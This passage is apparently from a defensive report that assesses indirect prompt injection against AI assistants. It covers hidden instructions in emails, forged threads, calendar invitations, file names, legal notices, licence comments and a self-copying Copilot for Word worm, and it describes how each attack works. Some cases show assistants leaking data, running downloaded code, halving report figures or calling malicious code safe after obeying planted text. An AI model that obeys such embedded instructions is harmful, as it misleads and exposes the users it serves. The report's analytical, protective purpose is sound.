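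The ten-out-of-ten result is weaker evidence than it sounds because Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words, to zero. At that setting, ten runs on the same email are close to one run repeated ten times. The test also used only one message and one model, and it left out every recommended safeguard. Gibney calls this design the most vulnerable way to build such a system. Copilot's refusals in Permiso's simplest test suggest that commercial products do better. The experiment is most useful for showing what can happen when a company quickly connects a model to its mailboxes with a one-line prompt and no filtering.

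A false summary does harm only if a person or other software relies on it. Gibney told ReversingLabs that a summarizer with permission to send email or approve requests would be a much more serious target. In *PromptSpy*, a separate Forcepoint study of email systems with several AI agents, Kumar points out that AI systems often process each other's output. The next agent in such a system would receive the wrong invoice amount without the email that contained the right one.

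### Outlook Copilot and the external sender setting

Håkon Måløy, the Norwegian data scientist who publishes as En Klype Salt, found another email flaw, CVE-2026-55145, in Outlook Copilot. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, he showed that hidden instructions in external emails could have three effects.

The first was to change meeting times in the daily summary that Copilot writes for its user. This doesn't require a way to send data out, and an employee might discover it only by missing a meeting.

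Måløy also made Copilot insert internal material into a reply addressed to the attacker. Because the reply itself carries the data out, blocking images and suspicious links wouldn't help. A reply can also carry instructions, which is how Morris II, an email worm researchers built in a laboratory, spread between assistants.

For the third effect, the email contained a fabricated tool result, which is text made to look like the output of a program that Copilot had called. Copilot then reported that the organization was under cyberattack. Role confusion, which Ye and colleagues studied using text in the style of a user's request, may explain this, but Måløy's demonstration doesn't establish that it does.

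Microsoft's advisory *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability*, published on 14 July 2026, states that customers must take action themselves. In Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, an administrator has to turn on external sender tagging, which marks messages from outside the organization. Microsoft's software can then identify the untrusted content and isolate it before Copilot receives it. An organization that leaves the setting off lacks this protection, even if its software is correctly installed and up to date.

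The setting suits a supplier's footer well, since the footer arrives in an external message. Quoted text is harder, because a colleague's reply comes from inside the organization even if most of it is the supplier's words. Microsoft doesn't explain in the advisory how the setting treats such a reply, and an organization that depends on the setting should ask.

| Flaw | Effect of the email | What the user had to do | Severity (0 to 10) | Fix |
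|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Copilot sent internal data to the attacker | Ask Copilot a question | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database | Microsoft, in 2025 |
| CVE-2026-26133 | Copilot added a false alert to a summary, and internal data to a link | Request a summary; click the link for data to leave | 7.1 | Microsoft, by 11 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55145 | Copilot gave false meeting times, put internal data in replies and reported a false cyberattack | Take some action, which the advisory doesn't specify | 6.3 | Microsoft, from July 2026, if the customer switches on external sender tagging |

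Microsoft had no record of criminals exploiting any of the three. The severity scores are a rough guide at best, since EchoLeak has two different ones. The ratings behind the 2026 scores differ only in that Microsoft assumes an attacker using CVE-2026-55145 already has low-level privileges. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the external emails in iTnews' account. Microsoft also classifies the flaw as tampering, yet rates its effect on confidentiality as high and its effect on integrity as low. Of Måløy's three effects, the leaking replies are the most likely reason for the high confidentiality rating.

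### Quoted threads

The thread quoted beneath an email is ordinary text in the body of the newest message, so the sender can edit it or make up the whole exchange. Mail systems can check which domain sent the newest message, but they don't check whether the quoted messages ever existed. A careful employee might search the mailbox for the originals, but an assistant that summarizes only the newest message has nothing to compare the thread with.

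Gibney led a second Forcepoint study on this weakness. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reports that the researchers wrote six test emails and presented the forged material in plain view, below blank lines, or hidden. They found that forged content in a thread could change the summary even if the email contained no hidden text and nothing phrased as a command.

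Like the false certificate in Li's compliance report, a forged thread misleads a model that is doing what its user asked. The thread need not contain any instructions, so it isn't strictly an embedded instruction, and an injection classifier that looks for instructions may be of little use against it.

Fraudsters already write fake email threads to deceive people. Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, describes a campaign of more than a million emails that Microsoft detected in early August. The attackers posed as senior executives and asked accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. They supported the request with a forwarded conversation between the supposed chief executive and ServiceNow, a business software company that they also impersonated. Smalley mentions no instructions for AI assistants. But if an accounts clerk asked an assistant for a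 summary, it could present the invented conversation as the background to a real invoice, whether or not the fraudsters intended this.

There is less evidence about genuine quotation, in which an employee's reply unintentionally repeats an outsider's embedded instruction. Neither Permiso nor Gibney tested whether an instruction still works after several rounds of replies. Quoting can change formatting, and some mail software cuts long threads, so not every copy of a footer will reach the model intact. To check whether one does, a tester can adapt the made-up-word test for file properties by putting the word in the footer of an external test account, exchanging a few replies, deleting the external messages and asking the assistant for the word.

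### Instructions in real phishing mail

Microsoft's email security team has searched customers' mail for embedded instructions hidden from people in invisible tag characters (Microsoft, September 2026). The first version of the search kept matching the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After the team excluded those flags, most of the remaining matches came from email security systems, mailbox providers and researchers who were testing or forwarding examples.

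On 9 February 2026, the number of matching messages rose from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million. It peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February and stayed high on weekdays until 15 May. Nearly all of these messages came from one phishing campaign that offered business loans. The team examined a sample and found no instructions to AI assistants. The senders had used the characters to hide financial words from spam filters.

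This is evidence that instructions hidden in tag characters were rare in email in early 2026, at least among the messages Microsoft could see. It doesn't cover instructions hidden in other ways, and the team read only a sample. It also shows that a count of suspicious characters can be misleading, since reporting the raw total as attacks on AI assistants would have overstated the number of attacks by millions.

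Even when an email contains an instruction for an AI system, the target is usually a security tool. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from 6 September 2025 whose hidden text told the scanner's language model to classify the message as harmless. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, June 2026) reports that attacks of this kind made up almost all the prompt injection that the email security company Sublime Security was seeing. Scholten and Filar call these attacks "indirect", and Sublime uses "direct" for emails that try to make an assistant act. Both are indirect prompt injection in the usual sense, so comparing Sublime's statements with anyone else's requires checking the definitions first.

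Phishing emails can also contain hidden text without instructions. In text salting, attackers add harmless hidden passages to confuse filters. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has identified more than one million such attacks. A researcher who had seen a few dozen distinct cases of innocuous hidden text in one week told IT Brew that he had not seen the method work.

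There is much less evidence of emails aimed at assistants. In July 2025, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking messages. The campaign that Barracuda analyzed in October 2026 is better documented. Mascellino reports that the sample email looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, both of which helped it get past filters that judge messages by sender reputation.

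The sample included a password-protected attachment and gave the password in the message. If the recipient opened the attachment, it would steal their credentials or install malware. The password also kept security software from inspecting the file, so the attachment could work without any AI. The hidden instruction was meant for recipients who overlooked the message, because an assistant that called it urgent might send them back to it. Adding such text to a phishing email takes almost no extra effort, which may be why attackers include it even though nobody has shown that it works.

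*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud with a more ambitious instruction, which Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The senders posed as chief executives or co-founders of the target companies and sent invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company, mainly to financial controllers. They offered a 10% discount that was about to expire and included forged reply chains to make the request look like part of a longer conversation.

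The hidden text used tag characters and was addressed to any AI agent reading the mailbox. It told the agent to forward the email and its invoice to an address that appeared to belong to the target company's own accounts payable department. An invoice that arrives from the financial controller's mailbox could look as though the controller had approved it. Trent also suggests that it could start an automated payment process. The instruction could work only on an agent with permission to forward mail, since a summarizer could at most have repeated it.

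The campaign came eight months after the loan emails that used the same characters only to disguise words. It also differed from the attacks Sublime had mostly been seeing in June, which targeted security tools. One campaign doesn't establish a trend, and companies that sell protection against prompt injection have a commercial interest in finding it. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, a page advertising its product, calls attacks on agents through email "a fairly new attack type".

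As with Barracuda's campaign, the number of messages is unknown, and Trent doesn't report any working assistant that obeyed the hidden instructions. Sublime did test its sample on several models. Some never revealed the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some flagged the message as an attack and recommended reporting it. Trent doesn't mention any model that forwarded the invoice.

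## Calendar invitations and shared file names

A calendar invitation arrives by email, but the event it creates can outlast the email. Depending on an employee's settings, the calendar may add the event before the employee responds, so an outsider who knows the employee's email address may be able to put text in the calendar. When the employee later asks an assistant about the week's meetings, the assistant has to read the outsider's event along with the others to answer.

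An assistant retrieves an ordinary email only if it relates to the user's question, but a calendar event only has to fall on the right dates, which the sender chooses. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used calendar invitations to make Google's Gemini assistants open a window, leak the titles of the user's meetings and stream video from a phone. They call this a half-click attack because the victim has to ask about meetings or mail, which the victim probably does several times a day anyway.

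*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which divides such attacks into stages, classifies the event's persistence as dependent on retrieval. The embedded instruction can act whenever the user asks about events, but it won't necessarily do so every time. A recurring event should give it more chances, because a question about almost any week would bring a weekly meeting's text back into the model's input. This is an inference from how calendars work, since Nassi and colleagues don't report a test with a recurring event.

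Removing an invitation email may not remove the event from the calendar. *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (Zorz, 2026) reports that email security companies have seen a sharp rise in attacks through malicious invitations. TechSpot's *PSA* attributes a similar warning to Sublime Security and adds that email filters are missing these invitations. These phishing attacks show that attackers already use calendar invitations as a delivery route, but they target people and so aren't evidence of attacks on assistants. In August, Google (2026) announced that Google Calendar users can now block a sender, which removes the current event and stops new invitations from that person.

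### Which invitations reach the calendar

Google Calendar has three settings for incoming invitations. The most permissive, "From everyone", adds all invitations sent directly to the user's address. According to Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar*, an invitation sent to a group address still needs a reply before it appears. The strictest setting adds an invitation only after the user replies to it.

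The middle setting adds events automatically only if the user knows the sender. Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) introduced it in July and defined known senders as people in the same company domain, the user's contacts, and anyone the user has interacted with before. The setting keeps out strangers but not a supplier whose account an attacker has taken over. Nassi and colleagues point out that a hostile coworker or spouse would also pass. They add that Google warns users the setting may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it.

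Sources differ on which setting is the default. thenote.app's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, a summary of a change that Google began rolling out on 14 August 2026, gives the default as "From everyone". Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, a help page updated on 1 September 2026, says that by default Google Calendar automatically adds events only from senders the user has interacted with before. *Google Calendar "Unknown senders" email invitations*, from Zeeg, another scheduling service, says that the restriction became the default for some users on 15 February but doesn't give the year. These sources could all be right if the default depends on the type of account, or if Google changed it for individual users and left the administrators' setting unchanged. Google's page for administrators, *Automatically add events to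 calendars*, lists the three options without naming a default, so an organization has to look up its own setting.

The August change did give administrators more control. Until then, they could choose a default for their staff, but any user could override it. Now they can remove options so that, for example, nobody in a department can automatically accept invitations from strangers. Neither this control nor a stricter default removes events already in a calendar, because Google applies changes to the default only to future invitations.

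### *Invitation Is All You Need*

Nassi and colleagues studied the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. They worked on their own accounts and considered embedded instructions from invitations, emails and shared documents. They reported the results to Google in February 2025 and published them that August.

The attacks depended on how Gemini divided its work. A central model, the orchestrator, planned each task and called specialized agents for Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and the phone's own functions. To contain a compromised agent, Google let only the orchestrator start agents and kept each agent's working context private. But the Calendar agent returned event titles to the orchestrator as part of its output, so an instruction in a title reached the model that could start all the other agents.

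In a typical demonstration, the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events and then thanked it for the answer. Gemini responded to the thanks by turning on the boiler or opening the window. The delay would make the cause harder to recognize, since the victim's last message had nothing to do with the calendar, the boiler or the window.

The researchers grouped 14 scenarios into five threat classes. They rated the risk of each twice, first as they found it and then assuming Google had adopted a set of defences they proposed.

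| Threat class | What the embedded instruction does | Scenarios, with risk before and after the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes Gemini's answers during one session | Abusive content (High, Low); spam (Medium, Very Low); phishing (Very High, Medium) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Enters Gemini's assistant memory and affects later sessions | Disinformation (Low, Very Low) |
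| Tool misuse | Makes the agent that read it misuse its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events (Medium, Very Low) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Makes Gemini start a different agent | Opening a window (Critical, Medium); turning on a boiler (High, Low); switching lights (High, Low) |
| Automatic app invocation | Makes Gemini open another app on an Android phone | Downloading a file (Medium, Very Low); locating the user (High, Low); streaming video through Zoom (Critical, Medium); leaking meetings (Very High, Medium); leaking emails (Critical, Medium); spreading a worm (Critical, Medium) |

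The paper describes new demonstrations for 11 of the 14 scenarios. For disinformation, it relies on another researcher's earlier attack on Gemini's memory. The phishing scenario is the spam demonstration with a more dangerous link, and the worm is a proposed extension of the email leak. The successful leaks were small. One sent out six event titles in a web address, and the other sent out the subject of a single email the same way. An attacker could still learn a lot from subjects and titles, particularly in a company that is negotiating a merger or dismissing someone.

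### How the study scored risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They score each scenario's impact and likelihood, then look up the combination in a matrix.

Impact has financial, operational, safety and privacy components. Each gets a rating from negligible to critical, and the highest rating becomes the overall score. Opening a window remotely has negligible financial impact because it costs nothing directly, and minor operational impact because the user can easily close it again. Its safety impact is severe because a burglar could climb in. The researchers rate its privacy impact as critical because someone could photograph the user at home, so the scenario's overall impact is critical.

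Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The scores for the window scenario follow.

| Factor | Before the defences | After the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of graphics processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (doctoral-level skills in AI) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
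| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (details of the defences) |
| Preparation time | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User interaction | 2 (a frequent question) | 2 (a frequent question) |
| Average | 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5 | 7 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.17 |

An average of 2.4 or more counts as Very Likely, and an average from 0.6 up to 1.2 counts as Unlikely. In the matrix, a critical impact is a Critical risk if it is Very Likely and a Medium risk if it is Unlikely.

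The proposed defences include keeping the agents' contexts separate, checking their inputs and outputs against fixed rules, and asking the user to confirm actions taken after an agent reads outside material. Another defence is to run the request both with and without the outside material and ask for confirmation if the results differ. With these defences, the risk in every scenario falls to between Very Low and Medium.

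The paper's main result is that 73% of the threats pose a High to Critical risk before any defences, but its list of scenarios puts ten out of 14, or 71%, at that level. The 73% matches the paper's summary table, which has 15 rows because it counts the video scenario twice. The researchers carried out that scenario through both an invitation and an email.

How far each result depends on the researchers' judgment matters more than which figure is chosen. The first result would hold even if every scenario lost four points from its likelihood total, because the same ten would still rate High or above. The second could change with a single point, because a total of seven is only just low enough to count as Unlikely. One more point would raise the average to 1.33 and return six scenarios, including the window, the video and both leaks, to High. A reader who thinks an attacker could prepare in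 under a month, or could manage without a cluster of processors, would have reason to add that point.

The scores after the defences are also estimates of what an attacker would need. The researchers did not build the defences and attack them.

"Likelihood" here means how easy an attack is to mount, so it can't be used to estimate how many people will suffer one. None of the six factors measures how often Gemini follows the hidden instructions. The study gives no success rates, so an attack that worked once in twenty attempts would get the same score as one that worked every time. The factors also leave out the calendar's invitation setting, which can stop a stranger's event from appearing. The researchers discuss this setting separately and assume that most people keep the default.

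The impact scale is designed for a private individual, so a loss of more than $10,000 is critical. A large company might consider that loss minor and worry much more about a leaked meeting title. An organization could reuse the method but would need its own scale. It should also expect some inconsistency between assessors, since the paper itself is inconsistent about disinformation. The text describes the impact as minor, which would make the risk Medium, but the summary table lists the impact as negligible and the risk as Low.

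The scoring is better for comparing scenarios. Nearly all the attacks were equally easy to mount, so the danger depends mainly on what Gemini can control. An event title that could only spoil a summary became much more dangerous once the assistant could open windows.

### Google's defences and Miggo's finding

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) describes five defences around Gemini, in addition to training the model to resist attacks. Classifiers filter malicious instructions out of content such as emails and files. Extra text around the prompt reminds the model to keep to the user's task. A third defence removes suspicious links and blocks images from external addresses, the channel that EchoLeak used. Gemini may also ask the user to confirm a risky action, such as deleting a calendar event. Finally, the user sees a notice when a defence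 has stopped an attack.

Nassi and colleagues note that these defences were missing or ineffective when they ran their tests. In a reply printed in the paper, Google says that it sped up work already in progress, extended user confirmation to more sensitive actions, and improved its link filtering and classifiers. It then reran the researchers' attacks, and many variations of them, to check that the defences held. Google also calls the attacks "theoretical" in the reply, although the researchers had recorded them on video in Google's live product.

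In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed another way to attack Gemini through an invitation, with the instruction embedded in the event's description rather than its title. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that when the user asked about their schedule, Gemini summarized their meetings, including private ones, and wrote the summary into the description of a new event that the attacker could read. Gemini then gave the user a harmless answer. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026), the attack depended on Gemini's access to event titles, descriptions, attendees and times, which it uses to answer ordinary questions.

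Neither account identifies the defences that failed, but the attack's design may explain why the first round of fixes did not prevent it. The data left through the calendar itself, so there was no external image or suspicious link to block. Miggo also stresses that the instruction looked like a reasonable user request. An injection classifier would have trouble recognizing such an instruction, because the harm came from who was asking and where the answer went.

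User confirmation should have been a better obstacle, because it doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. But SecurityWeek reports that Gemini created the event without any user interaction beyond the question that triggered it. Miggo's attack showed that a new event can expose information to other people, even though creating an event looks safer than deleting one, which was Google's published example of a risky action. Asking for approval of every new event would irritate people who use an assistant to schedule meetings, but a narrower rule could require confirmation only when Gemini has just read an outsider's text and other people will be able to see the new event.

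Google's tests after the 2025 report would have had difficulty anticipating Miggo's attack, which combined a different field with a different way of getting data out. Rerunning known attacks and their variants shows whether the reported problem is gone, not whether a new combination will work. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, concedes that Google will have to keep working on the problem. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tools, outside researchers and public reports, then generates variants to retrain its defences. Staff can quickly change some rules, including those for confirmation, links and sequences of tool calls, because they are in a central system, but retraining a classifier or a model takes longer.

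Gavish also says that Google simulates attacks on Workspace apps with and without each new defence to measure its effect. These tests provide a kind of evidence that the 2025 study lacks, but the post gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how much safer Gemini has become. The number of places to protect also keeps growing. In August 2026, Google launched a version of Gemini in its Chat app that can search a user's mail, files and calendar, so a question asked in Chat can now lead Gemini to an outsider's event.

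### Calendar events in other assistants

Researchers have since found similar problems in products from Anthropic and Perplexity. The consequences were more serious than a leaked schedule because these assistants could access the user's computer.

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published in February 2026, describes a flaw in add-ons that connect Anthropic's Claude to other software. A user who had connected a calendar and a program that can execute commands asked Claude to check the latest events and take care of them. One event contained instructions to download and run code, which Claude followed without asking for confirmation. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Anthropic decided not to fix it at that time.

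LayerX calls this a zero-click attack, though the user did have to make a request. The request was vague, which makes the case harder to judge than Miggo's. Somebody who puts tasks in their own calendar might want Claude to carry them out, and the instructions were in plain view in the event. LayerX argues that calendar data should never reach a program that can run commands unless the user has knowingly agreed. This argument is strongest for events that someone else created. An assistant that distinguished the user's own entries from outside invitations could still be useful for the user's entries while treating invitations with caution. LayerX's test starts with the malicious event already in the calendar, so the invitation settings still affect whether a stranger could place it there.

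The following month, Zenity (2026) disclosed a group of flaws in browsers whose AI agents act for the user, including Perplexity's Comet. Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* describes how a routine calendar invitation led Comet to read files on the user's computer and send them to an attacker. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that the researchers could also take over the user's account with the password manager 1Password, because the agent worked in a browser where the user was already logged in. Perplexity and 1Password both released fixes, but some are optional, and The Decoder says the default configuration remains exposed.

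All of these cases come from researchers' tests. Calendar events therefore get the grade *demonstrated on a commercial product*, with examples from three companies. The rise in malicious invitations suggests that criminals could easily adopt the method, but it doesn't show that they have.

### File names and document titles

An assistant can read a file's name without opening the file. When a user asks which documents a client has shared recently, for example, the software has to give the model a list of names. People can see the names too, although a list may cut off long ones.

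Nassi and colleagues list shared file names, event titles and email subjects among the carriers that could affect Gemini. Their summary table attributes four scenarios to Google Docs: abusive content, spam, phishing and disinformation. But the first three are forms of short-term context poisoning, and according to the text, an event title triggered every demonstration of that class. The disinformation scenario comes from earlier work. Every attack text printed in the paper was an event title or an email subject. File names therefore have the grade *warned of*.

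An attack through a file name would also score slightly lower under the study's method. Nassi and colleagues treat questions about recent Google documents as less common than questions about meetings or mail, so they would give the attack one point for user interaction instead of two. Its likelihood score would fall from 2.5 to 2.33, which lowers the rating from Very Likely to Likely. With a critical impact, the risk would then be Very High, which is still serious enough to justify a test.

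The term "document title" has two meanings. In Google Docs, the title is the name that appears in the file list. A Word file or PDF can also have a title in its stored properties, separate from its file name, but there is little evidence that assistants read that field. Results from testing one kind of title may not apply to the other.

File names could plausibly carry instructions too, since attacks through event titles and email subjects have succeeded. All of these are labels that another person can write and that software passes to the model as plain text. So are business names on a map. Nassi and colleagues warn that someone could put an instruction in the name of a fake restaurant and wait for users to ask Gemini where to eat, though they did not test this either.

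## Templates, boilerplate and documents that copy instructions forward

Templates and old documents can both carry an embedded instruction into a new file. When a consultant starts a proposal from the firm's template, Word copies the template's text unchanged, including any hidden parts, and AI plays no role until somebody asks an assistant about the proposal. When an analyst asks an assistant to draft this quarter's report from the last one, the assistant writes new text, so the embedded instruction reaches the new report only through self-replication, in which the model follows an instruction to copy it.

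A template spreads a hidden instruction more reliably than self-replication, where the instruction tells AI models to copy it into the documents they write. If staff write 200 proposals a year from a template that contains an instruction, all 200 start out with it. A better model reduces the harm but not the number of copies, whereas self-replication stops wherever a model ignores the instruction. However, a planted proposal template affects only proposals, while a self-replicating instruction could pass from a market analysis into a budget, and from there into a board paper.

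### Company templates

To plant an instruction in an official template, an attacker needs permission to edit the file, which usually means being an employee or taking over an employee's account. Templates that a company downloads or gets from a business partner are easier targets. An assistant will probably receive the planted instruction, because a document made from a template is an ordinary Word file, and Li found that hidden text in Word files reaches commercial assistants.

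No attack through an official company template appears to be public. Search Engine Journal's list of well-known hidden-instruction cases from July 2025 to August 2026 includes no such attack. The closest case is from February 2026, when Microsoft found that 31 companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to get themselves into assistants' memory. The companies did this to promote themselves, so nobody had tampered with their standard text. The list also includes a study of 196,682 résumés that found hidden instructions in about 1% of them. Résumés resemble templates in that an applicant can send the same file to dozens of employers.

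The other documents on record are one-offs. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a Brazilian case in which two lawyers put invisible text in a petition, telling the court's AI tools to review the petition but not challenge it. The court found the text and fined them. OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) reports that a US court sanctioned a plaintiff for hiding instructions in filings, although the court doesn't use AI. In each case, the filers were targeting a single court. If the Brazilian lawyers had put the text in their firm's standard petition, it would have appeared in other clients' filings too.

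Hidden instructions in official templates therefore stay at the lowest grade of evidence, *warned of*. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because a company that found such instructions in its own template would have little reason to announce it.

### Legal notices

Boilerplate attracts attackers because it is repeated, and also because legal notices often already contain instructions, such as a request to delete a misdirected email. TechTalks' *New prompt injection attack weaponizes fine print to bypass safety* (2025) describes LegalPwn, an attack that exploits the weight language models give to copyright notices, terms of service and confidentiality clauses. The AI security company Pangea developed and named the attack.

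Pangea's *Abusing Legal Disclaimers to Trigger Prompt Injections* reports tests on 12 models from seven companies. The researchers asked each model to analyze a program containing a reverse shell, which lets an outsider control the computer that runs it. A comment in the program instructed the model to describe the code as safe. In most tests, the researchers put this instruction inside one of six kinds of legal notice. They also varied the system prompt, the developer's standing directions to the model.

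| Test | Embedded instruction | System prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | None | All 12 models reported the malicious code |
| 2 | Same, inside a legal notice | None | Several models called the code safe |
| 3 | Same, inside a legal notice | Review the code and warn of vulnerabilities | Mixed: some models resisted, others did worse than before |
| 4 | Same, inside a legal notice | Also put safety first, whatever the user asks | One attack succeeded |
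| 5 | A more elaborate instruction, inside a legal notice | None, ordinary and strict, in turn | Worked on several models, but much less often with the strict prompt |

The comparison between the first two tests is the most informative, since the same instruction failed on its own and worked inside a notice. The legal style may not explain all of the difference, because the notices also contained extra orders and Pangea did not test official-sounding text without them. Still, the result fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a text's style can affect a model more than the label identifying its source.

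Four of the models resisted every attack: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Microsoft's Phi 4 and Meta's Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4 is a safety classifier trained for this task, not a general assistant. ChatGPT 4o failed the fifth test even with the strict system prompt. Pangea doesn't give the number of trials per model, and its account of the third test is inconsistent. According to the summary, the ordinary system prompt helped Grok 4 and made no difference to the other models, but according to the detailed results, it made some of them worse.

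The researchers also tried the attack on two coding products. Google's gemini-cli, a command-line assistant for programmers, classified the malicious project as safe and recommended running the command that opened the reverse shell. GitHub Copilot described a malicious file as a simple calculator. Legal notices in source code are therefore graded *demonstrated on a commercial product*. Pangea did not test notices in contracts, email footers or Word templates.

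These results are from mid-2025 and may be a poor guide to current products. By July 2026, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.6. Pangea's report doesn't mention a fix or a response from Google or GitHub. It does report that Pangea's own product, AI Guard, detected every attack, but that is less impressive because Pangea also designed the test. The effect of the strict system prompt is more useful to an organization. It shows that a bare model and a product built on it can respond differently to the same notice, so only a test of the product will show what employees are exposed to.

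### Licence text that an assistant copies

Many open-source licences go further than a disclaimer and legitimately require anyone who reuses the code to keep the licence notice with it, which careful programmers do. *Prompts Gone Viral* (Yeung, 2025) describes how the security company HiddenLayer used this convention to make an embedded instruction copy itself, in an attack the company calls CopyPasta.

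The researchers set up a small template project of the kind programmers use as a starting point. Its README, the file that introduces a project to its users, contained a hidden comment with an instruction presented as a licence. When they asked Cursor, an AI code editor, to create a new project from the template, it inserted the line of code that the instruction called for and wrote a new README with the same instruction in a hidden comment. The inserted line only contacted HiddenLayer's website, but Yeung warns that a real attacker could add a backdoor or steal data.

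Three other coding assistants, Windsurf, Kiro and Aider, also copied the instruction into new files. In some interfaces the user could see the comment or the added code, which made the attack much less effective. Yeung attributes the copying partly to system prompts that make coding assistants take licensing seriously. That is plausible, but the post doesn't report testing the same instruction without the licence disguise, as Pangea did in its first test for LegalPwn.

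CopyPasta combines both kinds of copying. People can pass the template project around unchanged, and each assistant that builds on it then writes further copies. Yeung considers this more practical than Morris II, the laboratory email worm, because people usually check an assistant's emails before sending them. But CopyPasta is also easy to notice because it changes many files at once, adding an unexpected licence to the end of each, and some code editors ask the user to approve every change.

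The grade *demonstrated on a commercial product* also applies to HiddenLayer's tests of the four assistants as they were in September 2025. Yeung doesn't report any fixes.

### The Copilot for Word worm

On 28 July 2026, Håkon Måløy showed that Copilot for Word could copy an embedded instruction from one document to the next. Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, called this the first hidden text he had seen that was designed to copy itself. CopyPasta had already copied itself in README files almost 11 months earlier. Måløy more narrowly calls his attack one of the first public demonstrations of a self-propagating document worm in a mainstream commercial office suite.

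His account on En Klype Salt illustrates the danger with an example. While writing a financial report, an employee finds a market analysis on a site they trust and saves a copy, unaware that an attacker has broken into the site and hidden instructions in the document. Copilot uses the analysis as a source, changes figures in the report and copies the instructions into it. When the employee shares the report and a colleague later uses it to draft another, the instructions take effect again, even though the colleague has never seen the market analysis.

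In the demonstration, the hidden text instructed Copilot to halve every financial figure in a quarterly report and to copy the whole instruction into the new document and hide it there. According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, the text presented the copying as source tracking, a disguise similar to CopyPasta's licence. Copilot received the hidden text as plain text and carried out both steps without telling the user.

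The error could grow with each report. If a company's revenue was $8 million, the first report would say $4 million, and a second report based on the first could say $2 million. Anyone who knew the business would probably notice such a large error, but correcting the figures would leave the hidden instruction in the file.

Måløy also showed that the user doesn't have to choose the malicious file. *Hidden instructions in the document* (Topfer, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the user only asked Copilot to write a quarterly report. Copilot searched the user's OneDrive for relevant material, found the malicious file and followed its instruction. An employee who saves a supplier's analysis and forgets about it could therefore be exposed months later.

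The last stage of the demonstration left out the attacker's original document. The report Copilot had written was enough to affect the next draft, so deleting the original would not have stopped the spread. Topfer calls this a two-hop proof of concept. Måløy showed the instruction passing through two successive drafts but did not show it spreading through a working organization.

### What the worm needs in order to spread

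Each new copy requires somebody to draft or edit a document with Copilot while the affected file is part of the model's input, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. Smith adds in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* that the published test did not show any effect from receiving, previewing or opening the file. Computer scientists traditionally use "worm" for a program that spreads without human help, so Måløy's worm is closer to a virus, which attaches itself to files and depends on people using them.

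A simple calculation shows what determines whether such an instruction spreads or dies out. Suppose people use each affected document as source material in *r* later Copilot tasks on average, and Copilot copies the instruction in a fraction *q* of those tasks. Each affected document then produces, on average,

*R* = *r* × *q*

new ones. If *R* is above 1, the number of affected documents tends to grow with each round of drafting. If it is below 1, the chain tends to die out.

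If Copilot copied the instruction in 20% of tasks, a memo that one colleague reused once would have an *R* of 0.2, and the chain would usually end there. A standard market analysis that ten people used for their own reports would have an *R* of 2. The documents that organizations reuse most, such as templates, would therefore spread the instruction furthest.

Neither number is known. Måløy has not published a success rate, and *r* depends on how an organization works. The Next Web reports that Microsoft has more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, so there are many opportunities for reuse, but most documents probably never become a source for another.

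### Microsoft's two fixes

Måløy originally gave Microsoft 90 days before publication, then extended the period twice.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft, with videos, steps to reproduce it and the exact wording |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour and starts work on a fix |
| 3 April | Microsoft introduces a new version of the editing feature, Edit with Copilot |
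| 9 April | Måløy confirms that his original wording no longer works, then succeeds with a new task: changing financial figures |
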